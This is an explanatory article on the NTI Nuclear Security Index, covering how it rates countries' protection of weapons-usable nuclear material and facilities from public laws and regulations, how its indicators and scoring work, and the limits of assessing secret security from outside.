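# The NTI Nuclear Security Index: rating secret security from public information

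## What the Index is and why nuclear security is hard to judge from outside

The NTI Nuclear Security Index (the Index) is a public rating of how well countries guard against the theft of material that someone could use to build a nuclear bomb and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has published it since 2012, at first as the Nuclear Materials Security Index. The seventh and latest edition came out in September 2026 and covers 175 countries and Taiwan, most of which NTI ranks on a scale from 0 to 100. Its researchers assess security from outside, using public information such as laws, regulations and treaty records, because the details of guards, alarms and locks are mostly secret.

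### Theft and sabotage

Thieves who wanted a bomb would look for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235. Separated plutonium has been extracted from used reactor fuel at a reprocessing plant. NTI calls both weapons-usable nuclear material, and includes the plutonium in fresh mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium for power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount needed for one explosive device. NTI gives the agency's figures as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, either of which would fit in a rucksack as metal.

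Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the world's stock, according to NTI (2026), but the size of a stock is a poor guide to where a theft would happen. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-founded NTI, argued in the foreword to the first edition, NTI (2012), that terrorists would go where the material is most vulnerable. If Nunn is right, a research reactor with thirty kilograms and inattentive guards can be a bigger worry than a weapons complex, and a useful rating must also cover small holders.

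The first edition described how a theft might happen. An armed team could overwhelm the guards at an understaffed site or attack a convoy between sites. A quieter group could bribe or radicalise an employee who already has access. The edition also quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who said in 2008 that much of the material reported lost or stolen is never recovered, and that much of what is recovered had never been reported missing. An outsider cannot tell whether the owner of that unreported material failed to notice the loss or noticed it and told no one.

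A saboteur tries to make a nuclear facility release radiation, which doesn't require stealing material or building a weapon. A country that runs a power reactor therefore faces this danger even if it has no weapons-usable material. NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) lists the facilities that counted in that year's edition: power reactors that were operating or had stopped less than five years earlier, research reactors of 2 megawatts or more, reprocessing plants, and certain pools of recently discharged fuel. Sabotage at any of these could seriously harm the health of people living outside the site.

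In 2014, someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, forcing a reactor to shut down and causing roughly €30 million in damage. Investigators spent seven years on the case and established that the culprit was an insider, but they never had enough evidence to charge any particular person, according to an NTI (2026) article on the latest edition of the Index. According to the same article, nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage involved insiders, meaning employees, contractors or guards with legitimate access. Attacks from outside are also a current concern, and NTI cites drones and the military attacks on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The Index does not directly address accidents, which fall under nuclear safety, nor does it directly address smuggling or the spread of nuclear weapons to new states.

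### What governments keep secret

An attacker planning a raid wants to know how many guards are on shift, how soon reinforcements would arrive, where the sensors are and which doors they miss, so governments and operators keep these facts secret. The IAEA's guide for governments, *Security of Nuclear Information*, treats a facility's security arrangements, transport details and an organisation's personnel details as sensitive because easy access to them can help adversaries plan an attack. NTI says its researchers cannot find out details such as types of lock, surveillance systems and the thickness of walls.

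Another secret is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. It states their number, skills, weapons and tools, and may include an accomplice on the staff. Engineers and guard commanders then build a defence to beat those attackers, so anyone who read the description would learn what the defence does not have to stop and could plan a stronger attack. Outsiders can sometimes establish that a country's regulations require a design basis threat, which earned a point in the 2023 scoring scheme, but they cannot establish how many attackers it assumes.

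Known weaknesses are kept secret for the same reason. When a mock attack succeeds or an inspector finds a dead camera, the written finding could help a real attacker until someone fixes the fault. A draft guide by the IAEA (2024) quotes the agency's fundamentals, under which a state's legal framework should include rules to protect the confidentiality of sensitive information. A government that published its guard rosters for the sake of openness would be going against international guidance.

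When a government says nothing about its nuclear security, outsiders can't tell whether the protection is good or bad. NTI argued in 2012 that details of particular sites should stay secret, but that governments could publish their general approach to security, broad descriptions of their regulations and the size of their holdings without helping an attacker. Not every government accepts this. NTI found that, as of 2023, Israel and North Korea made none of their nuclear security regulations public.

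Nuclear security would be hard to measure even without secrecy. NTI cites both secrecy and the lack of internationally agreed quantitative indicators of performance as reasons why nuclear security is so hard to observe. Counting successful thefts and attacks does not work well because serious attempts are rare. A site that has lost nothing in thirty years may have superb protection, or it may never have been targeted by a competent thief. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence of how secure it is, even for the people who run it.

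### Why no international inspectorate publishes verdicts

The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, under a system known as safeguards, to check whether a government has diverted civilian material to a weapons programme. They count and measure material, and can discover after the fact that some is missing, but safeguards were not designed to prevent theft, although many people assume that the IAEA already checks security. A 2008 report by a commission on the agency's future, quoted by NTI, found that inspectors had no programme for systematically reporting security weaknesses they happened to notice. Coverage is also thinnest where the stocks are largest. The recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency, short of money, visits only a small proportion of those.

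Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments amended in 2005. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-24*, the amendment requires each party to establish, implement and maintain an "appropriate" physical protection regime. The word "appropriate" leaves much to the state's own judgement. The amendment took more than a decade to enter into force. Nicaragua's ratification in April 2016 brought the number of parties to the necessary 102, according to HSToday's *CPPNM Amendment Makes Nuclear Facility Protection Legally Binding*. The states that had joined were then legally bound to protect nuclear facilities, as well as material in domestic use and storage. Forty-seven countries had not ratified the amendment when NTI published the 2026 edition of the Index.

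The IAEA offers guidance and training and, on request, organises reviews by foreign experts, but states use these services voluntarily. The agency has no mandate to inspect the guards at a plutonium store and publish a grade. Nuclear-armed states would be especially unlikely to grant that mandate, since much of their material is in warheads or at military sites. NTI did not expect them to allow such inspections until they had made significant further progress on disarmament.

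### How the Index began and who makes it

In April 2010 the leaders of 47 countries met in Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit and promised to protect nuclear material better. They had not agreed which measures mattered most, and no official public database recorded how much material each country held, so nobody could readily track whether the promises were changing anything. The closest thing to a public survey was *Securing the Bomb*, a series of NTI-funded reports by Matthew Bunn of Harvard University. NTI published its first Index in January 2012, two months before a second summit in Seoul, and suggested in its press release that the governments meeting there use it to stimulate discussion and define their next commitments.

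Nunn wrote in the foreword that neither governments nor international institutions had attempted a global assessment of this kind, and he hoped that an independent international body would eventually take over the work. NTI still produces the Index, and has published further editions in January 2014, January 2016, September 2018, July 2020, July 2023 and September 2026. NTI slightly overstates the case when it calls the Index the only independent, transparent assessment of global nuclear security conditions. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* also surveys countries from outside, and 18 of its 78 items concern nuclear security. But the Index has no obvious rival for breadth on nuclear security, since the *Hiroshima Report* covers 34 countries and gives most of its attention to disarmament and non-proliferation.

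NTI produces the Index with a research partner from the Economist group, which publishes *The Economist*. The partner was the Economist Intelligence Unit for the first five editions, Economist Impact in 2023 and Economist Enterprise in 2026. For the first edition, the Intelligence Unit collected the data and built the spreadsheet model that turns answers into scores, drawing on a worldwide network of 900 analysts and contributors, while NTI concentrated on what the rating should cover. NTI campaigns for stronger nuclear security and makes recommendations to the governments it rates, so it helps that a separate research organisation proposes the scores. But the separation is limited, because NTI commissions the research and takes responsibility for the resulting analysis and recommendations.

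An international panel of experts advises both. In 2012 its members came from eleven countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States. They helped choose the indicators and set the scoring weights, which determine how much each part contributes to the total score. They did not score individual countries or supply information about them. The 2026 panel had fourteen members, and NTI states that they served in a personal capacity and that taking part does not imply endorsement. Some hold government posts, such as the nuclear security officer for Nigeria's national security adviser. These members know how protection works in practice, but they also work for governments that the Index rates.

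### The three rankings

NTI groups countries by what they have to protect, so that Denmark, which owns no plutonium, is not marked down for how it guards the material. The 2026 edition contains three rankings.

| Ranking | Countries and areas in 2026 | What NTI rates |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: Secure Materials | 22 with 1 kilogram or more of weapons-usable nuclear material | Actions to secure that material against theft |
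| Theft: Support Global Efforts | 154 with less than 1 kilogram or none | Actions to support nuclear security worldwide |
| Sabotage: Protect Facilities | 48 with power reactors, research reactors or similar facilities | Actions to protect those facilities against sabotage |

The two theft rankings divide all 176 countries and areas between them, according to whether they have nuclear material. The larger group has none, but is included because thieves could use those places as a hiding place, a staging ground or a transit route. The sabotage ranking, which NTI added in 2016, includes countries from both groups. Fifty countries and areas have material, facilities or both, and the twenty with both appear in a theft ranking for places with material and in the sabotage ranking. All three rankings use the same five categories, which range from the quantity of material in a country to its political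 stability. Since 2020 NTI has also published an unranked review of how countries protect radioactive sources, which could be used to make a "dirty bomb".

The first ranking has shrunk because countries have given up their material. NTI rated 32 countries as holders in 2012, 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016 and 22 in every edition since. Ten countries had removed all or most of their material: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam before the second edition, then Uzbekistan, then Argentina and Poland. A country that gives up its stock has nothing left to steal, which is about as solid an improvement as an outsider can record. But NTI relies on public information even to decide which countries are holders. It acknowledged in 2023 that some countries it counts as having no material may keep gram quantities at several places that together exceed a kilogram.

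### What NTI does not inspect

NTI has acknowledged the Index's main limit from the start. *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), NTI's report on the sixth edition, states that the Index "does not conduct reviews of security at nuclear facilities". Neither NTI nor its research partner tests fences or watches shift changes. In 2012 Nunn called security measures of this kind crucial and left it to governments to evaluate whether they work. A score of 100 is therefore the highest possible result under the Index's own criteria, and NTI warns against reading it as perfect security, or a zero as no security.

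To link a country's score to security at its sites, NTI explicitly assumes that a country with the appropriate laws and regulations is more likely to have sound security procedures at each facility than a country without them. This is reasonable as a claim about likelihood, since operators who must vet their staff by law will probably vet more of them than operators who are free to choose. But the score would be too high for a country whose regulator writes strict rules and never enforces them, and too low for one whose army guards a bunker very well under unpublished orders. The public documents alone might not reveal either error.

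## Choosing indicators that outsiders can check

NTI cannot visit a plutonium store, so it needs questions that a researcher can answer from public documents. It calls each question a subindicator, groups related subindicators into indicators, and sorts the indicators into five broad categories. In 2023 the ranking of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material used 74 subindicators, the sabotage ranking used 67, and the ranking of countries without such material used 29.

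NTI's *EIU Methodology* (2020), from the years when the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) did the research, gives the exact wording and scale of each question. The questions below use that wording and scale unless a later year is given. NTI made few changes for 2023, adding one question to the main theft ranking and revising three, but it made larger changes in 2026.

### Why NTI prefers yes-or-no questions

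One of the cybersecurity questions is, "Do domestic regulations or licensing conditions require nuclear facilities to protect against cyber attacks?" A country scores 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. It usually also scores 0 if researchers can find no public information.

NTI uses yes-or-no questions wherever it can because, it says, they limit subjectivity and make it more likely that another team would reach the same scores. If two researchers rated a country's nuclear cybersecurity six and eight out of ten, neither could show that the other was wrong. If they disagreed about whether a rule exists, they could check the regulations. But a question that teams answer the same way is not necessarily a good one, because they can agree that a country requires background checks without knowing whether anyone carries them out.

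Where a single yes-or-no answer would leave out too much detail, NTI uses a longer scale, often by adding up several yes-or-no answers. On staff vetting, for example, a country gets one point each for requiring drug tests, background checks and psychological checks.

### Quantities and sites

This category measures how much material a thief could steal and from how many places. For the quantity of weapons-usable nuclear material, the scale runs from 0 for 500 tonnes or more to 8 for less than 5 kilograms. For the number of sites with at least a kilogram, it runs from 0 for 100 or more to 3 for a single site. A military base counts as one site however many of its buildings contain material. NTI also scores the trend over the past four years, giving 0 for a growing stock, 3 for a steady one and 4 for a shrinking one.

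A government gains points in this category by having less material, keeping it in fewer places or moving it less. Doubling the guard at every store would not raise its score. Many governments do not publish exact figures, so NTI uses wide bands that allow for small errors in the estimates. These bands can also hide progress. If a country cut its stock from 95 tonnes to 15, it would still score 2 for quantity, and the change would show up only in the question about trends.

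The sabotage ranking ignores quantities. In 2023 it scored this category by number of sites, from 5 points for one site to 0 for 30 or more.

### Security and control measures

This category comes closest of the five to measuring protection, although researchers mostly score whether the law requires protection rather than the protection itself. It has seven indicators in the main theft ranking.

| Indicator | Example of a question, shortened | Scale |
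|---|---|---|
| On-site physical protection | Must operators test security against realistic threats, and hold regular mock attacks? | 0–2, one point for each |
| Control and accounting | Must operators measure material accurately, using calibrated equipment? | 0–2 |
| Insider threat prevention | Must staff pass drug tests, background checks and psychological checks? | 0–3, one point for each |
| Security during transport | Do national rules include the IAEA's transport guidelines? | 0–2, with 2 for the newer version |
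| Response capabilities | Must sites with larger quantities have an armed team on site? | 0–1 |
| Cybersecurity | Does the regulator require cybersecurity tests, at least once a year? | 0–2 |
| Security culture | Does the regulator use the term "security culture"? | 0–1 |

For physical protection, a country also gets a point if operators need it to obtain a licence, a point if they must pass on-site reviews to keep the licence, and a point if the rules require a design basis threat and updates to it. In the mock attacks listed in the table, guards face a team playing the attackers. These exercises can expose a defence that looks good on paper but fails in practice, so a rule requiring them is among the most informative in the Index. However, a country gets the point for having the rule, regardless of how well its guards perform.

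Accounting for material can reveal a theft that no alarm caught. Operators divide a site into "material balance areas", measure what enters and leaves each one, and compare the stock they should have with the stock they find. A thief might take a few grams at a time so that the shortfall looks like measurement error. Accurate instruments make such thefts harder to hide, and a country gets an extra point if its rules require operators to calibrate them against controlled standards. It gets another if each area must have a single custodian and a named deputy. A country gets full marks on control measures only if operators also check the identity of everyone who enters the protected area, and record who goes into the inner areas and who holds keys.

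Insiders can get past many of these measures, so NTI also scores how often staff must be vetted: 3 points for intervals of up to two years, 2 for up to five years, 1 for longer intervals and 0 if the rules specify no interval. For monitoring people at work in the inner areas, a country gets one point for requiring either technical surveillance, such as cameras, or a two-person rule, and two points for requiring both. Under a two-person rule, at least two people who understand the work must be present, so an insider would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. NTI reported in 2026 that vetting and other measures against insiders remained weak or absent.

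NTI calls material in transit particularly vulnerable, yet the index has only one question about security during transport. A country gets 1 point if its rules include the transport guidelines from the fourth revision of Information Circular 225, the IAEA's benchmark guidance on physical protection, and 2 points if they include those from the fifth. Routes, dates and escorts are secret, so a question about guidelines may be the most that outsiders can answer. The question will need updating soon because the IAEA is preparing to revise the circular again.

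The response questions cover what happens once an attack begins. Researchers give a country the point for an armed team only if its rules require the team to be both armed and on site. The requirement applies to sites with at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a country without such quantities gets the point automatically. Joint exercises between site guards and outside forces earn 1 point, or 2 if the rules require them every year. No question covers how long the outside forces would take to arrive, although the outcome of a raid could depend on it.

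Six questions cover cybersecurity, including whether the design basis threat or another official threat assessment considers cyber attacks and whether facilities must have a plan for responding to them. A country gets credit only if its rules specifically mention nuclear facilities, so a general law on critical infrastructure does not count. This makes the scoring consistent, but it could understate protection where a strong general law also covers nuclear plants.

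A question designed to be easy to check can fail to measure its subject well, as the one on security culture does. Security culture means the attitudes and habits that lead staff to take security seriously. Researchers look for the term "security culture" or "culture of security" in the regulator's rules or annual reports. In a language that has separate words for safety and security, "safety culture" does not count, even if the regulator has said that safety culture includes security. Any two researchers should reach the same answer, but a regulator could earn the point by adding a phrase to its next annual report without changing anyone's habits. Two companion questions are harder to satisfy. They cover whether operators must assess their staff's attitudes to security, and whether they must name a person responsible for some part of security and have that person trained.

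The sabotage ranking has no transport indicator and drops several questions about measuring material. Instead, NTI asks whether operators must match protection to the amount of radiation that sabotage could release. Researchers found this hard to score because the same regulations often cover both accidents and attacks. They gave credit only where a rule explicitly linked the level of security to the radiological consequences.

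### Global norms and domestic commitments

The global norms category mostly measures promises. A country scores 1 for signing the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and 2 for ratifying it. NTI also lists nine voluntary commitments, such as contributing to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund or sending a minister to the agency's latest nuclear security conference. NTI marks each commitment yes or no, and six yeses were enough for full marks in 2023.

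One question in this category covers IPPAS missions, the IAEA's reviews by invited foreign experts. On the 2023 scale, a country scored 1 for requesting or preparing for a mission, 2 for having hosted one and 3 if it had done so within five years. Publishing a summary of a recent mission raised the score to 4, and the top score of 5 was meant to reward publishing the full report. The score does not depend on what the experts found, so a country that learned of serious weaknesses can score as high as one that received a very favorable review. This at least avoids punishing a government for inviting criticism.

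The fourth category, domestic commitments and capacity, measures whether a government has turned its promises into laws and institutions. For example, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to take measures to secure nuclear materials, and a UN committee keeps a table of what each state has done. Researchers count the entries that concern nuclear security, out of a maximum of 117, and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 4.

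Another question in this category is whether the country has an independent agency regulating nuclear security. The answer is yes or no, but reaching it takes judgement, because the agency must be able to make decisions without control or pressure from other political bodies, both in routine work and in a crisis. A statute declaring the agency independent is not enough to show this. In 2026 NTI judged that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had lost some of its independence, and gave this as the main reason the U.S. score had fallen more than any country's ever had between editions.

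### Risk environment

The last category measures conditions in a country that its nuclear regulator can do little about. For corruption among public officials, a country scores from 0 if it is very pervasive to 4 if it is very rare. For domestic terrorism, a country scores 0 if it has an armed group that has carried out an attack with at least three attackers using automatic weapons or explosives, and 8 if it has no such group. NTI chose 8 so that this yes-or-no question would carry enough weight beside questions with more possible scores.

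Many of these questions are harder for outsiders to check than the questions about law. In 2023 the scores for political stability, governance and corruption came from the EIU's Risk Briefing, a proprietary service in which analysts rate countries and forecast their risks. Another team could disagree with an analyst's rating of the bureaucracy, but it could not settle the disagreement by reading a regulation. Numerical data can also be misleading. NTI gives a lower score to countries that have seized more illegal firearms, reasoning that seizures reveal trafficking, but a country may also seize more guns because its police are more active.

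The index scores countries without weapons-usable nuclear material only on global norms, domestic commitments and risk environment, so their ranking does not cover physical protections such as guards or vaults.

### From a published rule to a protected site

NTI assumes that good laws make good site security more likely, because a rule that a government has published probably binds operators, and facilities are probably better protected when it does. NTI leaves out locks, walls and surveillance systems only because they are secret, so it has to rely on the rules instead. It says that this omission does not mean these measures are unimportant.

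A published rule is good evidence that operators have a duty, especially if they could lose their licence to run the plant for breaking it. The duty means less if nobody enforces it, and NTI covers enforcement only in part. It asks about independent regulators and on-site reviews, and it gives the top score for the legal basis of nuclear material accounting only where the rules provide for enforcement. The absence of a published rule is much weaker evidence that operators have no duty, since a government may have imposed one in a classified order. China's published rules do not clearly list the checks that staff must pass, but experts told the researchers that its facilities do vet staff.

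Operators may also have a duty and fail to meet it. The NRC has detailed rules and its own inspectors, yet its 2025 security inspections produced 64 findings. Most were of very low security significance, and two led to escalated enforcement. This suggests that operators in a well-regulated country follow most of the rules most of the time, which supports the inference. But the total was 48 percent lower than in 2024. The NRC attributes the fall partly to fewer findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and partly to a change in how it inspects. Outsiders cannot tell how much came from better compliance, because the details of each finding are not public.

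The weakest inference is from obeying a rule to being secure, because the rule may require too little. A country gets the same point for having a design basis threat whether its operators must be able to defeat three attackers or thirty. NTI also acknowledges that governments update regulations infrequently and that the rules often lag behind changes in threats and security practice. In 2026 it found that cybersecurity requirements in most countries were outdated, incomplete or untested against current threats.

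Inferring countries' security from their requirements works best when the requirements differ widely. A country that requires background checks, surveillance and mock attacks probably protects its material better than one that requires none of them. If two countries require all three, how well they carry out these measures matters more, and the index's questions provide little information about that.

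### When the state sets only the result

Nuclear regulators have traditionally told operators which measures to take, such as what fence to build and how often to test staff. Some countries now use outcomes-based regulation, in which the state sets the required result, such as withstanding a particular kind of armed or cyber attack, and each operator decides how to achieve it. Supporters argue that operators then take more responsibility for their security, try new methods and adapt faster when threats change.

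A checklist of rules can miss good practice. Some countries have replaced drug or alcohol tests at fixed intervals with continuous vetting. They train all staff to watch for and report unusual behaviour in their colleagues, and each report leads to a formal check of that colleague. Someone might notice that a colleague has begun drinking heavily months before the next scheduled test would have taken place. Yet a rule that sets no interval would score 0 if the question about vetting frequency were read literally, while a rule requiring a check every two years would score 3.

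Economist Impact, NTI's research partner in 2023, decided such cases one by one. This is fairer to a country with good continuous vetting, but less consistent than asking yes-or-no questions, since another team might judge the same system differently. Giving full marks automatically would also be a mistake, because continuous vetting relies on people reporting their friends, and an outsider cannot see whether they do. Other parts of security have the same problem, because a detailed government rule is often public, but an operator's own plan for meeting a required result is usually secret. NTI said in 2023 that its partner expected outcomes-based regulation to have a growing effect on the index's method and ranking.

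### What NTI changed in 2026

The 2026 edition gives more credit for rules that require regular testing of security plans and systems. Earlier editions already had points for mock attacks, joint exercises and cybersecurity tests, but many other questions gave full credit for a written requirement alone. A plan that guards have to rehearse is more likely to work than one they never practice, so the change brings the Index a little closer to measuring performance. Researchers still score the requirement to test, not the results, which remain secret.

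NTI also rewrote its cybersecurity questions, with advice from two technical specialists, to cover current ways of protecting sensitive digital assets and managing risks from suppliers. The earlier questions gave credit for rules that made operators catalogue their sensitive digital assets, but none dealt specifically with suppliers. A country could therefore get full marks without requiring any operator to check whether equipment or software had been tampered with before delivery.

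NTI also added questions about the nuclear fuel cycle. It now asks whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing facilities, reprocesses its spent fuel or sends it abroad for reprocessing, uses plutonium-based fuel, and has made progress towards permanent disposal. Earlier editions counted certain processing plants and recorded whether stocks had grown. The new questions focus more on the policies that make stocks grow, and NTI found that countries operating reprocessing plants contributed most to rising stockpiles. The new questions also build into the rating NTI's position that the risks from reprocessing are unnecessary, which a government that regards plutonium as a useful fuel would probably dispute.

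The earlier questions dealt mainly with thieves and terrorists, and very little with armies. Since 2026, countries have also received credit for two commitments, though neither can physically stop an attack: ratifying Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions and supporting the IAEA's seven principles for nuclear safety and security during armed conflict.

NTI now maps armed conflict and violent demonstrations and scores them by their distance from nuclear facilities. The old scale rated armed conflict for a country as a whole, so an insurgency could lower the score even if it was a thousand kilometres from the country's only reactor. NTI's sources include the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data dataset and the Conflict Barometer, which a research institute in Heidelberg publishes. Other researchers can check a mapped event against news reports more easily than they can check an analyst's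 overall impression of a country.

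## Collecting the evidence and scoring countries that publish little

According to NTI, researchers start with a country's laws and its nuclear regulator's website. They also read government and academic reports, international organisations' websites, and local and foreign news, and they interview experts. They did most of this work for the 2023 edition between June 2022 and February 2023. Many of the specialists at Economist Impact, NTI's research partner that year, read the local language, which helps when a rule appears only in an untranslated decree.

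Researchers can answer most questions about security by checking whether a country's regulations contain the requirement. They cannot look up the size of a country's stock this way, because most governments do not declare all their material. Economist Impact relied mainly on the declarations of civilian material that some governments send to the IAEA, and on estimates by two research groups, the Institute for Science and International Security and the International Panel on Fissile Materials. If an estimate was a range, such as 5 to 10 kilograms, researchers used the midpoint. If a country gave only the total weight of its mixed oxide fuel, they assumed that 5 to 8 percent of it was plutonium. They counted material in the country where it was stored, even if another country owned it.

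For some questions, researchers also need a rule about what counts as evidence. Governments often announce progress on nuclear security. In 2023, Economist Impact gave credit for an announcement only if it accompanied an international or regional meeting on the subject and described specific steps taken in the previous two years. A new regulation or a converted research reactor would count, but an announcement that reported only the ratification of a treaty would not.

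When Economist Impact reviewed earlier editions, it found a limited number of cases in which new information had appeared, earlier researchers had missed a law, or the current team disagreed with the old score. Yes-or-no questions reduce the need for judgement but evidently don't eliminate it.

### Asking governments to check the draft

In early December 2022, NTI and Economist Impact sent draft scores to the 49 countries and areas that had weapons-usable nuclear material, nuclear facilities covered by the sabotage ranking, or both. Officials had about three and a half months to reply, until mid-March 2023. NTI had planned to allow six to eight weeks for the 2018 edition.

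In a step NTI calls data confirmation, officials received a form with the draft scores and could agree or disagree with each one. If they disagreed, they could propose another answer and justify it. Where researchers had found no public information, they also asked officials whether a rule existed. A government could therefore tell them about a classified regulation without publishing it.

Economist Impact made the final decision. When a reply was unclear, it asked the officials to clarify. It would presumably do the same if a country's regulator and ministry contradicted each other, and then compare their reasons. It updated the data until 1 April 2023.

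The review probably corrects scores that are too low more often than scores that are too high. An official who sees that researchers have overlooked a regulation has a good reason to send it to them, but much less reason to report an undeserved point. Countries that reply are therefore likely to score somewhat higher than equally well-protected countries that do not.

Private answers also make the Index harder to reproduce, because another team cannot repeat a score that depends on an official's unpublished reply. NTI prefers public sources for this reason, but it accepts private answers to get better information about countries with classified rules.

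A score can also rise during a review because the organisation under review has improved. Publish What You Fund's *aid transparency index verification and review process* reports that scores rose by an average of 6 points during the process in two earlier editions of the index, which rates how openly aid agencies publish their data. The group attributes improvements to agencies acting on its feedback. An aid agency can publish missing data within weeks, but a nuclear regulator would struggle to write a new regulation in three and a half months. Changes during NTI's review are therefore more likely to come from corrections and extra information than from better security.

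### Who answered in 2023

Slightly more than half of the governments replied, but the countries with the most dangerous material were less likely to do so.

| Group | Approached | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with weapons-usable nuclear material | 22 | 10 |
| Other countries and areas with nuclear facilities | 27 | 16 |
| **Total** | **49** | **26** |

The ten holders of weapons-usable material that replied were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to reply. China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not. China had taken part in 2020 but is not on the 2023 list.

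Before the 2018 edition, NTI wrote that more than half of the governments with weapons-usable material had taken part in earlier editions, so ten out of 22 looks like a small decline. The comparison is rough because the group was larger in those editions. NTI does not state in its introduction to the 2026 edition how many governments replied.

Russia and the United States, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, did not officially check their 2023 drafts. This matters much less for the United States, whose civilian regulator publishes detailed rules, than for a country that publishes little, where a government's reply might be the only way for researchers to learn that a rule exists. Secretive states, several of which have nuclear weapons, therefore probably have the least reliable scores.

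Some comparisons are uneven because British officials had checked the United Kingdom's draft, but French officials had not checked France's. A difference of a few points between the two countries could arise just because British officials pointed out regulations that researchers had missed.

### What researchers use in place of missing rules

In 2023, when researchers could find no rule and the government would not discuss it, Economist Impact could give a 0, ask experts, or score a proxy (something observable that stands in for what researchers cannot see). It made special arrangements of this kind for five countries.

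| Country | What researchers used where public rules were missing or unclear |
|---|---|
| China | Experts or secondary sources on security tests, staff vetting, reporting, control measures, security culture and the regulator's independence |
| Russia | Experts or secondary sources on staff vetting, insider threat training and the regulator's independence |
| Iran | The quality of its armed forces, and assumptions about transport and armed response |
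| Israel | The quality of its armed forces, and assumptions about vetting, transport, armed response and cybersecurity |
| North Korea | The quality of its armed forces, assumptions about vetting, transport and armed response, and experts or secondary sources on accounting, vetting and transport |

The military proxy replaced the questions on physical protection at nuclear sites, where a country can normally earn up to 5 points. In Iran and North Korea the armed forces have the main responsibility for guarding these sites, and in Israel a civil defence force does. Economist Impact therefore gave each country a single score for how sophisticated its military was. A country would get 0 if it invested nothing in military research and had very old equipment, 2 if it had a mixture of old and new equipment, and 4 if it made huge investments and had new, highly sophisticated equipment. No country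 could get 5, because Economist Impact thought full marks inappropriate for a state that had published nothing on the subject.

A state with capable armed forces can probably guard a building well if it chooses to, so the proxy is better than a guess. But the scale measures research spending and equipment quality, which reveal little about whether guards are alert or whether an officer with keys takes bribes. An army with obsolete tanks might still guard its only plutonium store closely.

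The cap of 4 also does not stop a secretive country from outscoring a more open one. Suppose a country's published rules make security a condition of the licence, require on-site reviews and include a design basis threat, but do not require tests or mock attacks. It would score 3 out of 5, while a secretive country with the most advanced armed forces would score 4.

For several other questions, Economist Impact assumed that a military in charge of nuclear sites imposes strict rules. Iran, for example, publishes its rules on vetting staff but not its rules on responding to an attack. Because state security and intelligence forces protect the sites, researchers inferred that unpublished rules require those forces to be able to respond. The assumption is fairly safe for the question about armed guards, because soldiers at a nuclear site are very likely to be armed. It is less safe for vetting,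 which researchers also inferred from military control in Israel and North Korea. Soldiers can be insider threats too, and strict discipline does not prove that anyone has checked their backgrounds.

### Israel, North Korea and Taiwan

Israel does not publicly acknowledge its nuclear programme, so it publishes no rules for protecting it. Economist Impact could not get expert opinions on Israel's nuclear security either, although it got them for the other difficult countries.

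The index did not use the military proxy for Israel's control and accounting of nuclear material, because the people who guard plutonium do not usually measure it too. Economist Impact and its experts thought Israel more than likely had regulations on the subject, but they scored it conservatively because "the burden of proof is on Israel". Since they deliberately scored Israel lower than their own best guess would have justified, the score is not simply an estimate of how well Israel accounts for its material.

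The researchers were more generous on cybersecurity. Israel's armed forces have a unit that defends the country's critical computer systems, and the researchers gave Israel partial credit because they were confident that the unit also protected nuclear facilities. Other countries got no credit for general laws on critical infrastructure. Israel thus benefited from an inference that the researchers did not make for more open countries, although a working military unit may be better evidence than a general law.

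Researchers had a little historical information about how North Korea's nuclear sites work, which they called minimal at best, and used experts or secondary sources to score its control and accounting. North Korea could therefore earn points for accounting based on what outsiders reported, while Israel was expected to provide the proof itself. Neither government had published any regulations, so this difference came from what other evidence was available.

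Unlike countries that publish little, Taiwan has well-established public nuclear regulations, but because of its international status it does not belong to the United Nations or the IAEA and cannot join most treaties. Economist Impact gave it credit for equivalent domestic rules. For the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention, researchers also relied on a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that legally binds Taiwan to follow the amendment. That agreement took effect in June 2014, so Taiwan gets the point in the 2016 and later editions but not in the 2012 and 2014 editions.

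Taiwan also cannot submit a report on Resolution 1540 to the United Nations, but it wrote and published one, which researchers scored by the same criteria as other countries' reports. These decisions took judgement, but anyone who disagrees can check them against Taiwan's documents, which isn't possible with any unpublished rules that Israel and North Korea may have.

### Whether silence deserves a low score

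NTI argues that a low score is appropriate for a country that publishes nothing about its nuclear security, because the public and other governments have less reason to be confident in that security. The argument concerns assurance, meaning the grounds others have for believing that material is safe, rather than protection, meaning the security a thief would encounter. A country with strict but secret rules can have strong protection and still give weak assurance.

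A 0 can thus mean that a country has no rule or that researchers could not find one. NTI acknowledges the same ambiguity in its unranked review of radioactive sources, where a "No" on a few indicators can mean either a negative answer or missing data.

This affects how to read the findings as well as the scores. In October 2026 NTI wrote that only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities required annual cybersecurity assessments. If researchers still treated silence as they did in 2023, they counted only those for which they found or accepted evidence of a requirement, and the true number could be higher. NTI also named France among the countries that do not require joint exercises between guards and outside forces. France may have no such requirement, or it may have one in a document that researchers have not seen.

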